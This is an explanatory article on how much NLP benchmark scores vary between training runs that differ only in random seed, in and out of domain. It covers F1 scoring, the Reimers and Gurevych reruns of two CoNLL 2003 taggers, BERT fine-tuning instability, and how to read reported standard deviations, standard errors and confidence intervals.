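# Run-to-run standard deviations in NLP benchmark scores, in and out of domain

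## Parsers, taggers, F1 scores and random seeds

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds software for analysing and producing human language. Its researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are shared collections of text with the right answers marked by hand. Two copies of a neural network trained on the same data usually get different benchmark scores, even if the only difference between them is the number that starts the random number generator. Copies that score alike on text like their training data can also get very different scores on other text. The question is how large these differences get, what causes them, and how big a lead one system needs before anyone should call it better than another.

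### What the tools produce

Most of the evidence comes from a few tools that label the structure of text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the sentence "I prefer the morning flight through Denver" as an example in *Dependency Parsing*, a chapter of their standard textbook.

A part-of-speech tagger gives each word its grammatical category. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", "I" is a pronoun, "prefer" a verb, "the" a determiner, "morning" and "flight" nouns, "through" a preposition and "Denver" a proper noun. The task is harder than it looks because common words have several possible tags ("back" can take six). More than half the running words in the *Wall Street Journal* text that researchers use for this task are ambiguous.

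A named-entity tagger finds where each name in a text starts and ends and gives the name a type. In the example, it should mark only "Denver", as a location. The type can be ambiguous, as with "Washington", which may be a person, a city, a sports team or a government.

A constituency parser groups the words into nested phrases. Leaving out some inner layers, the result looks like this:

[S [NP I] [VP prefer [NP the morning flight [PP through [NP Denver]]]]]

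S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase and PP for prepositional phrase. Each bracket covers a stretch of words and has a label.

A dependency parser links each word directly to another word, its head, instead of grouping words into phrases. In "I prefer the morning flight through Denver", "I" attaches to "prefer" as its subject and "flight" attaches to "prefer" as its object. "The", "morning" and "Denver" all attach to "flight", "through" attaches to "Denver", and "prefer" is the root.

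A discourse parser connects units of roughly clause length across a whole document. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Discourse Coherence*, give the example "Jane took a train from Paris to Istanbul. She had to attend a conference." Under Rhetorical Structure Theory, the most common scheme for this task, the parser should mark Jane's journey as the nucleus (the more central unit), the conference as the satellite (the supporting unit), and the relation between them as Reason. Pairs like this combine into larger units until one tree covers the text.

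All of these tools have to choose between analyses that the grammar allows. Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", for example, has one tree in which the shooter is in the pajamas and another in which the elephant is. A typical neural constituency parser learns to score every labelled span of words and outputs the tree whose spans have the highest total score. When two trees have nearly equal totals, a small difference in what the network learned, caused by randomness in training, can change which one the parser outputs.

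### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a constituency parser by comparing its brackets with those in a reference tree that human annotators made or corrected. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, define a bracket as correct if the reference tree has one with the same start, end and label. Precision is the share of the parser's brackets that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference brackets that the parser found.

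Lecture slides from UT Austin contain a worked example in which a parser, given the sentence "She saw it", wrongly groups "She saw" into a noun phrase.

| Words covered | Reference bracket | Parser's bracket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She saw it | S | S |
| She | NP | none |
| saw it | VP | none |
| She saw | none | NP |
| it | NP | NP |

The parser proposed three brackets and two of them are correct, so precision is 2/3. The reference has four brackets and the parser found two, so recall is 2/4. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two numbers:

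F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7, or about 0.57

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. This matters because either number alone is easy to inflate. A parser that proposed only the outermost S bracket would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/4. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, while F1 is 0.40.

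Standard scoring leaves out the part-of-speech tags on single words. Counting them would raise this parse's F1 from 0.57 to 0.62, since the parser tagged "She" and "it" correctly. The usual scoring program, evalb, pools the brackets from all sentences in a test set, then computes a single precision, recall and F1. Researchers normally multiply the result by 100, and a "point" of F1 is one percentage point.

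Named entities are scored as whole names, and only an exact match counts. If a tagger marks "Jane" where the text has "Jane Villanueva", it has produced a wrong entity, which lowers precision, and missed the right one, which lowers recall.

Accuracy, the percentage of words tagged correctly, is enough to score a part-of-speech tagger. Dependency parsers get a labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words attached to the right head with the right label. A parser that gets both right for four of the six words in "Book me the flight through Houston" has an LAS of about 67%.

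### The usual test sets, and why a tenth of a point mattered

The usual benchmark for English parsing and part-of-speech tagging has long been the *Wall Street Journal* (WSJ) section of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with hand-corrected parse trees. For named entities it has been CoNLL 2003, which began as a contest at the Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* describes the English data as Reuters news stories from 1996, with four entity types: persons, organisations, locations and a miscellaneous class that includes adjectives like "Italian".

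Because everyone used the same test sentences, researchers ranked each new system directly against all the earlier ones by score, sometimes with a significance test. The scores had bunched together near the top. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, put part-of-speech accuracy on English treebanks at about 97% whatever the algorithm, which is also about how well people do. Giving every word its most frequent tag already scores 92%, so the serious competition was within five points. For parsing, Fried, Kitaev and Klein (2019), in *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers*, reported F1 scores of 95.64 and 95.71 for two parsers on the WSJ test. They called the two roughly comparable, but a leaderboard would have ranked one above the other for a 0.07-point difference.

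At 95.7 F1, only 4.3 points of error remain, and a gain of a tenth of a point removes about one fortieth of that error. That can look like respectable progress on a mature benchmark, so small margins were often enough to claim a new best result.

The best-documented case is from named-entity recognition. In 2016 Ma and Hovy reported an F1 of 91.21 on CoNLL 2003 and described this as a significant improvement over a system by Lample and colleagues, which had scored 90.94. The English test set holds 5,648 entities, so the 0.27-point gap is a net difference of roughly fifteen entities. In 2003 the contest's organisers, Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, had judged a larger gap of 0.45 points between the top two English entries not significant.

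Mistakes in the reference labels also limit how small a difference a test set can detect. Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, cite an error rate of about 3% in the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech tags and conclude that gains above 97% accuracy are probably due to chance. For their own experiments, they cut the training set from over 38,000 sentences to 500, which lowered accuracy to about 95% and left some room for differences between designs to show.

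### Training data, seeds and runs

A benchmark has training, development and test data. The system learns from the training data. Its developers use the development data to choose settings, such as the size of the network, and often which of several trained copies to keep. The test data are only for the final score. The English part of CoNLL 2003 has 14,987 training sentences, 3,466 development sentences and 3,684 test sentences. The organisers kept the development and test data separate so that nobody would tune a system to the test data.

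Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its errors on the training data are small. The process uses random numbers in several places, and Reimers and Gurevych list the main ones:

- The weights start at random values.
- The program shuffles the training examples before each pass through the data.
- Dropout, a technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, needs a fresh random choice every time.

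A random seed is the starting number for a computer's random number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same seed. Changing the seed changes the random choices made in training, even if the architecture, data and settings stay the same. Fixing the seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but as Reimers and Gurevych point out, there is no reason to prefer one seed to another, so a score from a fixed seed is still only one of many possible scores.

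The seed matters because training can settle at many different sets of weights, called local minima, and the seed decides which one the network reaches. Some minima work better on new text than others. One explanation, which Reimers and Gurevych take from earlier work on neural networks, is that some minima are sharp, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the error steeply. The best weights for new text are never exactly the best weights for the training text, so a network in a sharp minimum tends to lose more accuracy on new text than one in a flat minimum.

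What a seed controls varies from study to study. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, started from BERT, a network already trained on a large body of books and Wikipedia text. Every copy began with the same BERT weights, and only the starting weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples differed. This is much less randomness than in a network trained from scratch, so comparing the spreads in two papers requires knowing what each one varied.

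A run is one complete training with one seed, and it produces one trained model, which is a particular set of weights. A learning approach is the architecture, training procedure and settings used to produce the model. One approach can produce many different models. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, argue that researchers routinely use evidence about a model to support claims about an approach. They give two examples in which the comparison was between individual trained models. The organisers of a 2017 contest on sentence similarity called the winning entry "the best overall system", and an image-recognition paper described a 2013 contest winner as the "year's best approach".

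The usual significance test can reliably estimate whether model A would probably still beat model B on more text from the same source. It can't show whether another run of A's recipe would beat another run of B's, because it uses only one output from each, but a significant result is easily mistaken for evidence of this. Ma and Hovy made a claim about their approach, but the 0.27-point difference came from one reported score on each side.

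### In-domain, out-of-domain and stress tests

An in-domain test set is held-out text from the same source as the training text. For example, the WSJ test section is in-domain for a parser trained on the WSJ training section. Text from the same source can still differ. In CoNLL 2003, the English training stories date from late August 1996 and the test stories from December, so some of the people and events in the news will have changed. The German training, development and test articles all come from a single week.

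An out-of-domain test set is naturally occurring text that differs in source or genre from the training data. Fried and colleagues trained parsers on the WSJ and scored them, with no further training, on the Brown corpus, the English Web Treebank and the Genia treebank of biomedical text. Text of the same genre can also be out of domain. *Why Can't Discourse Parsing Generalize?* (Liu and Zeldes, 2023) found that discourse parsers trained on the standard English newswire data did not generalise well even to other news.

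A stress set contains examples built to test one ability. HANS, the one McCoy and colleagues used, is for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. Systems can do well on ordinary test data for this task with the crude shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. HANS includes pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". It also has matching pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, and random guessing would score 50% overall.

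McCoy and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for any test examples that come from a different distribution than the training set, which includes both Genia and HANS, but scores on the two mean different things. A parser may have to handle biomedical text, and its F1 on Genia estimates how well it would do so. A low score on HANS is evidence that a model relies on a particular shortcut. It does not estimate the model's error rate on text that people actually write, because HANS consists of artificial sentences, such as ones about doctors paying actors.

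### Mean and standard deviation

On any test set, researchers usually summarise the scores from several runs of one approach with the mean, or average, and the standard deviation, which is loosely the typical distance between a single run's score and the mean. Suppose three runs of one parser score 90.5, 90.6 and 90.7 F1, and three runs of another score 89.6, 90.6 and 91.6. Both have a mean of 90.6, but the standard deviation is 0.1 points for the first and 1 point for the second. A developer who trained the second parser only once could have published a score as low as 89.6 or as high as 91.6.

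## How much a score changes when only the random seed changes

The two parsers in that example were invented, but seed spread varies even more among real systems. Recent constituency parsers usually have a spread of about 0.1 points or less on WSJ text, and the name taggers of 2016 had a spread of about 0.2 to 0.25 points. Classifiers fine-tuned on a few thousand examples can have a spread of 10 points or more, partly because some runs fail outright.

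### From a seed to a different model

A run starts when the program fills the network with random weights. The program then repeats one step thousands of times. It takes a small batch of training examples, computes the gradient (how the error on that batch changes as each weight changes), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

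The gradient depends on the current weights, which examples are in the batch, and which units dropout has switched off. A new seed changes all three, so the first step differs. The second step then starts from different weights, so its gradient differs too, and so on through the run.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small an initial difference can make two training runs diverge. They removed all randomness from training, made two copies of an image classifier, changed one copy slightly and trained both on identical batches. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to send the copies to different solutions. Training error rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, which means the solutions lay in separate low-error regions. Networks can also look different because the same units appear in a different order, but reordering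 the units to match did not reduce the rise. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions.

Most of this sensitivity is at the very beginning of training. The same changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them 0.5% of the way through. Pretrained networks are also far more stable than networks with random weights, though they are still somewhat sensitive. When the team fine-tuned BERT on five language tasks, more pretraining did not reliably make it more stable. On two of the tasks, the fully pretrained version was the least stable of the three they tried.

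Fixing every seed still doesn't guarantee identical runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its last digit. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, includes a control of 24 training runs with the same starting weights, data order and training noise, leaving this arithmetic as the only source of variation. The single-weight result suggests that even tiny differences like these can change a run's outcome, at least for networks trained from scratch.

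The sources of randomness overlap, so their effects don't add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, over five models. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Two independent sources of those sizes would have combined to about 0.0105 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Five models per condition is a small sample, but *The FID Lottery* reports the same pattern with three sources. This is probably because any one source is enough to push training onto a different path, after which the others add little.

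A paper's random seed may control less than readers assume. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, the seed set the starting weights and dropout but did not change the order of the training data. All three runs saw the examples in the same order, so the published standard deviations are only a lower bound on the spread that would result if the seed changed the data order too. That spread is probably not drastically larger, but these three runs can't confirm it.

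### Two name taggers, 127 runs

Reimers and Gurevych ran the best-known test of seed effects in tagging. They used the published code for the two systems in the CoNLL 2003 dispute, one by Ma and Hovy and the other by Lample and colleagues, and changed only the seed. They ran the Lample system fewer times because it was slow to train.

| System | Published F1 | Runs | Lowest | Median | Highest | Standard deviation |
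| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

Ma and Hovy's published score was 0.27 points higher than Lample's, but their median score across reruns was 0.17 points lower. The two sets of rerun scores differed significantly under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions (p < 0.01). Lample's system also had the smaller spread (p < 0.05). Reimers and Gurevych concluded that Lample's implementation was better.

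Changing only the random seed could make Ma and Hovy's system look like a new record or worse than its competitors. Its best and worst runs were 1.01 points apart, or very roughly 57 of the test set's 5,648 entities. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001), even after correcting for the 86 seeds tried. So a significance test can give about as strong a result for two runs of the same system as for two competing systems.

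If each system's scores are normally distributed around their median, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.30 points. Ma and Hovy's system, which has the lower median, would then score higher in about 28% of such comparisons, and higher by at least the published 0.27 points in about 7%.

The published 91.21 is harder to explain, because it is higher than all 86 reruns. An ordinary draw from the same distribution would have a 1 in 87 chance of being the highest. Picking the best of several runs would make such a score more likely. An unnoticed difference in preprocessing or software versions could also be responsible, and Reimers and Gurevych mention both as common obstacles to reproducing results. We can't tell from the reruns which explanation is right. Lample's published 90.94 is also above the median of its reruns, but well within their range.

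The reruns compared two complete programs. Their main design difference is how they read the letters of a word, but they differ in other ways too. Ma and Hovy used a convolutional network, which looks at three letters at a time, and Lample's team used a recurrent network (an LSTM), which reads the whole word in order. When Reimers and Gurevych put both designs into the same program and tried 217 configurations on name tagging, each design was best in 36.4% of them, and leaving out the letters altogether was best in the other 27.2%. So Lample's implementation probably led for some reason other than how it reads letters.

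### Five tagging tasks

Reimers and Gurevych randomly chose 1,830 network configurations across five tagging tasks and trained each one twice with different seeds. The table gives the gap between the two runs, in accuracy points for part-of-speech tagging and F1 points for the other tasks.

| Task | Configurations | Median gap | 95th percentile | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging (Penn Treebank, 500 training sentences) | 269 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
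| Chunking, i.e. marking simple phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 385 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 406 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| All entity mentions, including phrases like "U.S. president" (ACE 2005) | 405 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
| Words that express events (TempEval 3) | 365 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the median gap between two runs is about 0.95 times the standard deviation, so the median column roughly estimates the standard deviation across seeds. For named entities, this estimate is about 0.4 points, compared with 0.24 and 0.18 for the two published systems, presumably because the randomly drawn configurations include some poor ones that train less steadily.

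The largest gap came from the ACE data, where one configuration scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with another. Reimers and Gurevych call it a rare extreme case. The gap is more than eleven times the median, and normally distributed scores would practically never differ by that much, so one of the two runs probably went wrong. A single run would not reveal this, and someone who saw only the 74.3 would probably have blamed the design.

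Design choices also affect the spread. In named entity recognition, the standard deviation over many configurations was 13.3 points with plain stochastic gradient descent (the update rule given above), which often failed to converge, and 0.9 points with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. It was 0.60 points with a final layer that scores the whole sequence of tags together and 0.82 points with one that chooses each tag separately. These figures mix the effect of the seed with that of the other settings, and Reimers and Gurevych left separating the two to future work.

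### Why the development set did not find the best run

To deal with this variation, researchers often train several copies of a model, keep the one with the best development score, and report that copy's test score. This worked badly for Lample's tagger, whose development and test scores had a rank correlation of 0.229 over the 41 runs (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With so few runs, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

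The run with the best development score (94.44) scored 90.31 on the test set, well below the median of 90.81. The run with the second-best development score (94.28) scored 91.00, which would have been state of the art at the time. The second run was 0.16 points worse than the first on the development set but 0.69 points better on the test set, and the test difference was significant (p < 0.002).

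Reimers and Gurevych explain that a local minimum that suits one sample of text may not suit another. The small differences between runs make this worse. A test-score standard deviation of 0.18 points is about ten entities, and a run can easily gain or lose that many on the development set through names that never appear in the test set. The best development score was also more than three points above any test score, so the two sets are not equally hard.

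### Fine-tuning from pretrained weights

Most taggers and classifiers since about 2019 start from a pretrained network such as BERT, so far fewer of their weights start at random. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much scores still vary. They used a version of BERT with 340 million weights, of which only the 2,048 in the final layer started at random. The tasks were deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a film review is positive (SST).

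Previous work had generally used one seed for everything. Dodge and colleagues used one seed for the final layer's starting weights and another for the order of the training examples. They trained every combination of the two, with 25 × 25 = 625 runs on each of the three small datasets (RTE, MRPC and CoLA) and 15 × 15 = 225 on SST, for a total of 2,100. They then compared the spread with one seed held fixed to the spread over all runs. The figures below are standard deviations in points on validation data. The score is accuracy for RTE and SST, the average of accuracy and F1 for MRPC, and a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100 for CoLA.

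| Task | Training examples | One seed fixed, the other varied | Both varied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 5.8 to 5.9 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 6.6 to 6.7 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 9.0 to 9.5 | 10.1 |
| SST | 67,000 | 0.24 to 0.28 | 0.28 |

Starting weights and data order contribute about equally to the spread in scores, even though only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights start out random. Fixing either one barely reduces the spread, which fits the overlap described above. It lowers the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by about a tenth or less on MRPC and RTE and by at most about a fifth on CoLA.

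The standard deviations on the three small datasets are more than twenty times that on SST, but it is misleading to read them as a typical distance from the mean. Some runs diverged, which means training broke down and the model ended up close to always guessing the most common answer. On MRPC and RTE the scores formed two clumps, one of working models and one of failures, so the standard deviation mostly reflects the distance between the clumps and how many runs landed in each. Failures often showed early, and on CoLA, Dodge and colleagues could have stopped the diverged runs halfway through the first of three passes over the data.

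They also found that some seeds were consistently better than others. Their statistical test compared the best seed with the worst, which is weak evidence, because the best and worst of 25 will look different even if all 25 are equivalent. Stronger evidence is that one set of starting weights came first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. This may not hold for networks trained from scratch. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) paired ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders during pretraining. A seed's original score barely predicted how well its starting weights did with other data orders (r = −0.12), or how well its data order did with other starting weights (r = 0.02). Only the combination appeared to matter, but the evidence is preliminary because each combination was run only once.

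A large search over random seeds can change how models rank. In Dodge and colleagues' search, the best BERT run on RTE scored 77.3, against 70.0 and 70.4 in earlier papers that used the same BERT. On MRPC, their best BERT run beat the published scores of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. But these are validation scores, which were also used to pick the best runs, and RTE has only 277 validation examples, so the same models would probably score lower on new text.

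### Taggers and parsers from 2025 and 2026

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, analysed name taggers fine-tuned with ten seeds on 61 datasets in 51 languages. For taggers built on XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, the F1 spread across seeds averaged 1.24 points when each tagger was trained on one dataset and 0.64 points when it was trained on a pooled sample of all 61. Most spreads were below one point, but a few very unstable datasets raised the average. Sälevä and colleagues suggest that smaller languages benefit from the extra training data.

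Constituency parsers vary less from seed to seed. *A generalized transition framework for identifying reduction domains in non-binary constituency parsing* (2026) reports six parsers that use features from a frozen BERT, with three seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.10 points on the WSJ test and 0.19 to 0.38 on the Chinese Treebank. The larger spread on Chinese could come from having less than half as many training sentences or a seventh as many test sentences. In *Exploiting Pre-trained Encoder-Decoder Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Constituent Parsing*, Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid (2026) fine-tuned whole networks to output the parse tree as text. Over three runs, their best parser scored 96.24 on the WSJ with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a version based on T5 scored 95.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12. Even so, a 0.07-point gap like the one between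 Fried and colleagues' two parsers is only about one standard deviation for many systems.

Scores on rare structures can vary much more than the overall score. One of Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid's parsers had a standard deviation of 0.07 points in overall F1 on English, but 2.19 points on phrases split by other words, such as "what ... do" in "What should I do?". Precision and recall can also vary more than F1. *Redact or Keep?* (2026) describes systems that find personal information in educational dialogues. One of them, built on the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma, had standard deviations over three seeds of 2.1 points in precision, 1.9 in recall, and 0.9 in F1 on ordinary text from one platform. A reader concerned mainly with missed names would need the recall figure.

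Recent papers still report failed runs. *Persuasion Index* (2026) reports ten fine-tuning runs of RoBERTa on each of several text-classification datasets. On one dataset, the mean accuracy was 69.7% with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. On another, one of the ten runs correctly identified no positive examples. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) reports a standard deviation in F1 of more than 20 points for XLNet trained on a sentiment task with 100 seeds.

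Every run behind these fine-tuning figures starts from the same pretrained network, so the figures leave out variation from the pretraining seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, that seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalised. This result comes from one experimental setting, and the share could be quite different for taggers. Still, a small spread over fine-tuning seeds shows only that results are stable for one copy of BERT.

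### Why a fixed seed is repeatable but not representative

Many researchers deal with randomness by fixing one seed, often 42, and publishing the score it gives. Other people can then reproduce the score, which helps with finding bugs and checking claims. In Korean dependency parsing, *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) reports a single score for the parser UDPipe, because retraining it on the same machine can produce the same model. For the parser Stanza, it reports a mean over five trainings, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.20 points. The repeatability of UDPipe's training does not show how much its score would change with a different seed.

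The F1 score of Ma and Hovy's system can vary from 89.99 to 91.00 depending on the random seed. If the system had come with a fixed seed, everyone who downloaded it would have got the same score, and repeating the experiment would not have shown where in that range the score fell.

Giving two systems the same seed does not make the comparison fairer, because the same seed can produce an unusually high score for one and an unusually low score for the other. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but different architectures use that sequence differently. If one network has an extra layer, that layer uses some of the numbers, and every later number serves a different purpose than in the other network.

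Reusing a seed does not always reproduce a training run. Three of the 36 training runs for the parsers with frozen BERT features stopped after 114 or 132 of 200 iterations and resumed with their random number generators restarted. Retraining one of these parsers with the same seed and no interruption will produce different batches after the point where the original run stopped.

Steven Bethard argued in 2022, according to Sälevä and colleagues, that researchers should optimise the seed like any other setting, and he warned against using seeds to estimate a distribution of scores. This makes sense for someone who needs one good model to deploy. Dodge and colleagues' results support it where training often fails, since a model that always gives the same answer is easy to spot on a development set. The argument is weaker for choosing among runs that all worked. With Lample's tagger, for example,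 the model that scored best on the development set was one of the worse models on the test set.

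## What a reported standard deviation measures

Most of the spreads quoted so far are standard deviations, computed from as few as three runs or as many as several hundred. The figure after a "±" in a results table can also be a standard error or a confidence interval. Even when computed from the same scores, one of these three measures can be almost three times as large as another.

### Three "±" figures from the same five runs

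Suppose five runs of a parser, differing only in the seed, score 95.0, 95.5, 95.6, 95.6 and 95.8 F1, with a mean of 95.5. These invented scores vary more than those of most recent parsers, to keep the arithmetic simple.

The sample standard deviation, s, comes from the distance between each score and the mean:

s = √( sum of (score − mean)² / (n − 1) )

The distances are −0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their squares add up to 0.36. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives 0.09, and the square root of that is 0.30 points. The divisor is n − 1 because the mean is calculated from the same five scores, so it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and dividing by n would make the variance too small on average. Some software, including the numerical library NumPy by default, divides by n, which would give 0.27 here. With three runs, dividing by n gives a standard deviation 18% smaller than dividing by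 n − 1.

The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean:

standard error = s / √n = 0.30 / √5 = 0.13

If someone repeated the whole five-run experiment many times, the means would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is the standard error. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs. More runs also make the estimate of the standard deviation across individual runs more accurate, but they do not systematically reduce it.

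A 95% confidence interval for the mean is a range built so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean:

mean ± t × s / √n = 95.5 ± 2.78 × 0.13 = 95.5 ± 0.37

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the number of runs. The familiar multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval only when the standard deviation is known exactly. When s is estimated from the runs, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors contains the true mean about 88% of the time with five runs and about 81% with three.

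| Printed result | What the "±" is | What it describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95.5 ± 0.30 | Standard deviation | How far single runs typically fall from the mean |
| 95.5 ± 0.13 | Standard error | How uncertain the mean is |
| 95.5 ± 0.37 | 95% confidence interval | A range for the true mean |

A reader who mistook the 0.13 for a standard deviation would think the parser is more than twice as stable as it is. None of the three figures gives a 95% range for the next run, which has to cover both the uncertainty of the mean and the variation of a single run. The half-width of that range is t × s × √(1 + 1/n), or 0.91 points, so the parser could plausibly score anywhere from about 94.6 to 96.4 if retrained once.

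Recent papers use all of these conventions. In *FACE* (2025), a paper on concept extraction, the "±" is the standard deviation over five seeds. The shaded bands in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) are ±1.96 standard errors over 20 runs, or ±0.44 standard deviations. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni, 2026) uses 95% bootstrap intervals, based on recomputing the score for 10,000 samples drawn with replacement from the results.

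Readers can convert between a standard deviation, a standard error and a confidence interval if they know which one a paper reports and how many runs it covers. An unlabeled "± 0.30" over five runs could mean a standard deviation of 0.30, of 0.67 (if it is a standard error) or of 0.24 (if it is a confidence interval).

Authors also need to state what varied. Kim and colleagues' intervals describe how much a result depends on which outputs and tasks were sampled, while a standard deviation over seeds describes how much it varies between training runs. Even "three seeds" can be ambiguous, as in the study of image-and-text models, where changing the seed did not change the order of the training data.

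### A few runs pin the spread down poorly

The standard deviation is itself an estimate, and with few runs it is a bad one. If scores follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, 95% of its values lie between 0.484 and 11.14. Solving for σ gives the interval for the true standard deviation:

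from s × √(4 / 11.14) = 0.6 s to s × √(4 / 0.484) = 2.9 s

For the invented parser, with s = 0.30, the true standard deviation could be between 0.18 and 0.86 points. The table below shows the same calculation for other numbers of runs.

| Runs | t | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4.30 | mean ± 2.48 s | 0.5 s to 6.3 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | mean ± 1.24 s | 0.6 s to 2.9 s |
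| 10 | 2.26 | mean ± 0.72 s | 0.7 s to 1.8 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | mean ± 0.47 s | 0.8 s to 1.5 s |

The intervals are lopsided because a few runs can easily have similar scores by chance. With three runs, the measured standard deviation has a 22% chance of being less than half the true one.

In 2026, Fernández-González and Outeiriño Cid's best parser had a standard deviation of 0.02 points over three runs, so its true spread could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.13. Their T5 version had 0.12, six times as much, but this is at best suggestive evidence that it trains less steadily. If two parsers had the same true spread, three runs of each would still give standard deviations that differ by a factor of six or more about one time in twenty. For comparison, Reimers and Gurevych measured a standard deviation of 0.24 points over 86 runs of Ma and Hovy's tagger, which gives an interval of only about 0.21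 to 0.28.

These intervals assume normally distributed scores. Small samples are also misleading when a system sometimes fails outright. If one run in ten fails, three runs will include no failure 73% of the time, and five runs 59% of the time. Most papers on such a system would therefore report a small standard deviation, and the rest a much larger one.

### Ranges, best runs and lopsided scores

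Some papers print the lowest and highest scores instead. The range is easy to understand, but it tends to grow with the number of runs, because another run can widen it but never narrow it. For normally distributed scores, the average range is 1.7 standard deviations for three runs, 3.7 for 20 and 5.0 for 100. A range over three runs therefore can't be compared with one over 86.

The same effect makes the best run a poor summary. On average, the best of three runs is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. Suppose two teams train the same parser, whose test scores have a standard deviation of 0.30 points, and each publishes its best score. If one team trains it 20 times and the other three times, the first team's score will be about 0.3 points higher on average. That is more than the 0.27 points by which Ma and Hovy's published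 score beat Lample's.

Choosing the run by its development score avoids this bias, because the test score plays no part in the choice. Its test score is then a fair estimate for the chosen model and, as long as the paper reports n, for the procedure "train n copies and keep the best on development data".

Scores also often spread unevenly around the mean, which a single "±" doesn't show. In Reimers and Gurevych's reruns, the worst run of Ma and Hovy's tagger was 0.65 points below the median, and the best was 0.36 above it. For Lample's tagger, the worst was 0.62 below and the best 0.33 above. Both taggers have a longer tail of bad runs than of good ones, so an error bar of equal length on each side makes bad runs look rarer than they are.

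The problem is worst when scores form two clumps, as in Dodge and colleagues' fine-tuning runs. In an invented example, four runs score 88 and a fifth fails and scores 50. The mean is 80.4 and the standard deviation is 17.0, but no run scored within 7 points of the mean, and an error bar of two standard deviations would reach 114. Listing the five scores would take less space than explaining this.

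*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of self-improvement in language models, reports results for each of its three seeds. On the same 175 problems, training with a majority-vote method gained 20 problems and lost 11 with one seed, gained 19 and lost 29 with another, and gained 18 and lost 24 with the third. The mean is a net loss of about 2 problems with a standard deviation of 10. Those two figures alone would hide that the method helped with one seed and hurt with the other two. The paper does not pool the seeds into a single p-value, on the grounds that three are too few.

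### Safe and risky uses of seeds

In June 2021, Steven Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for the phrases "random seed" and "neural network". After removing irrelevant results, he read the remaining 85 articles, published from 2015 to 2021, and sorted them by how they used seeds. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classed the use in 48 of them, or 56%, as risky.

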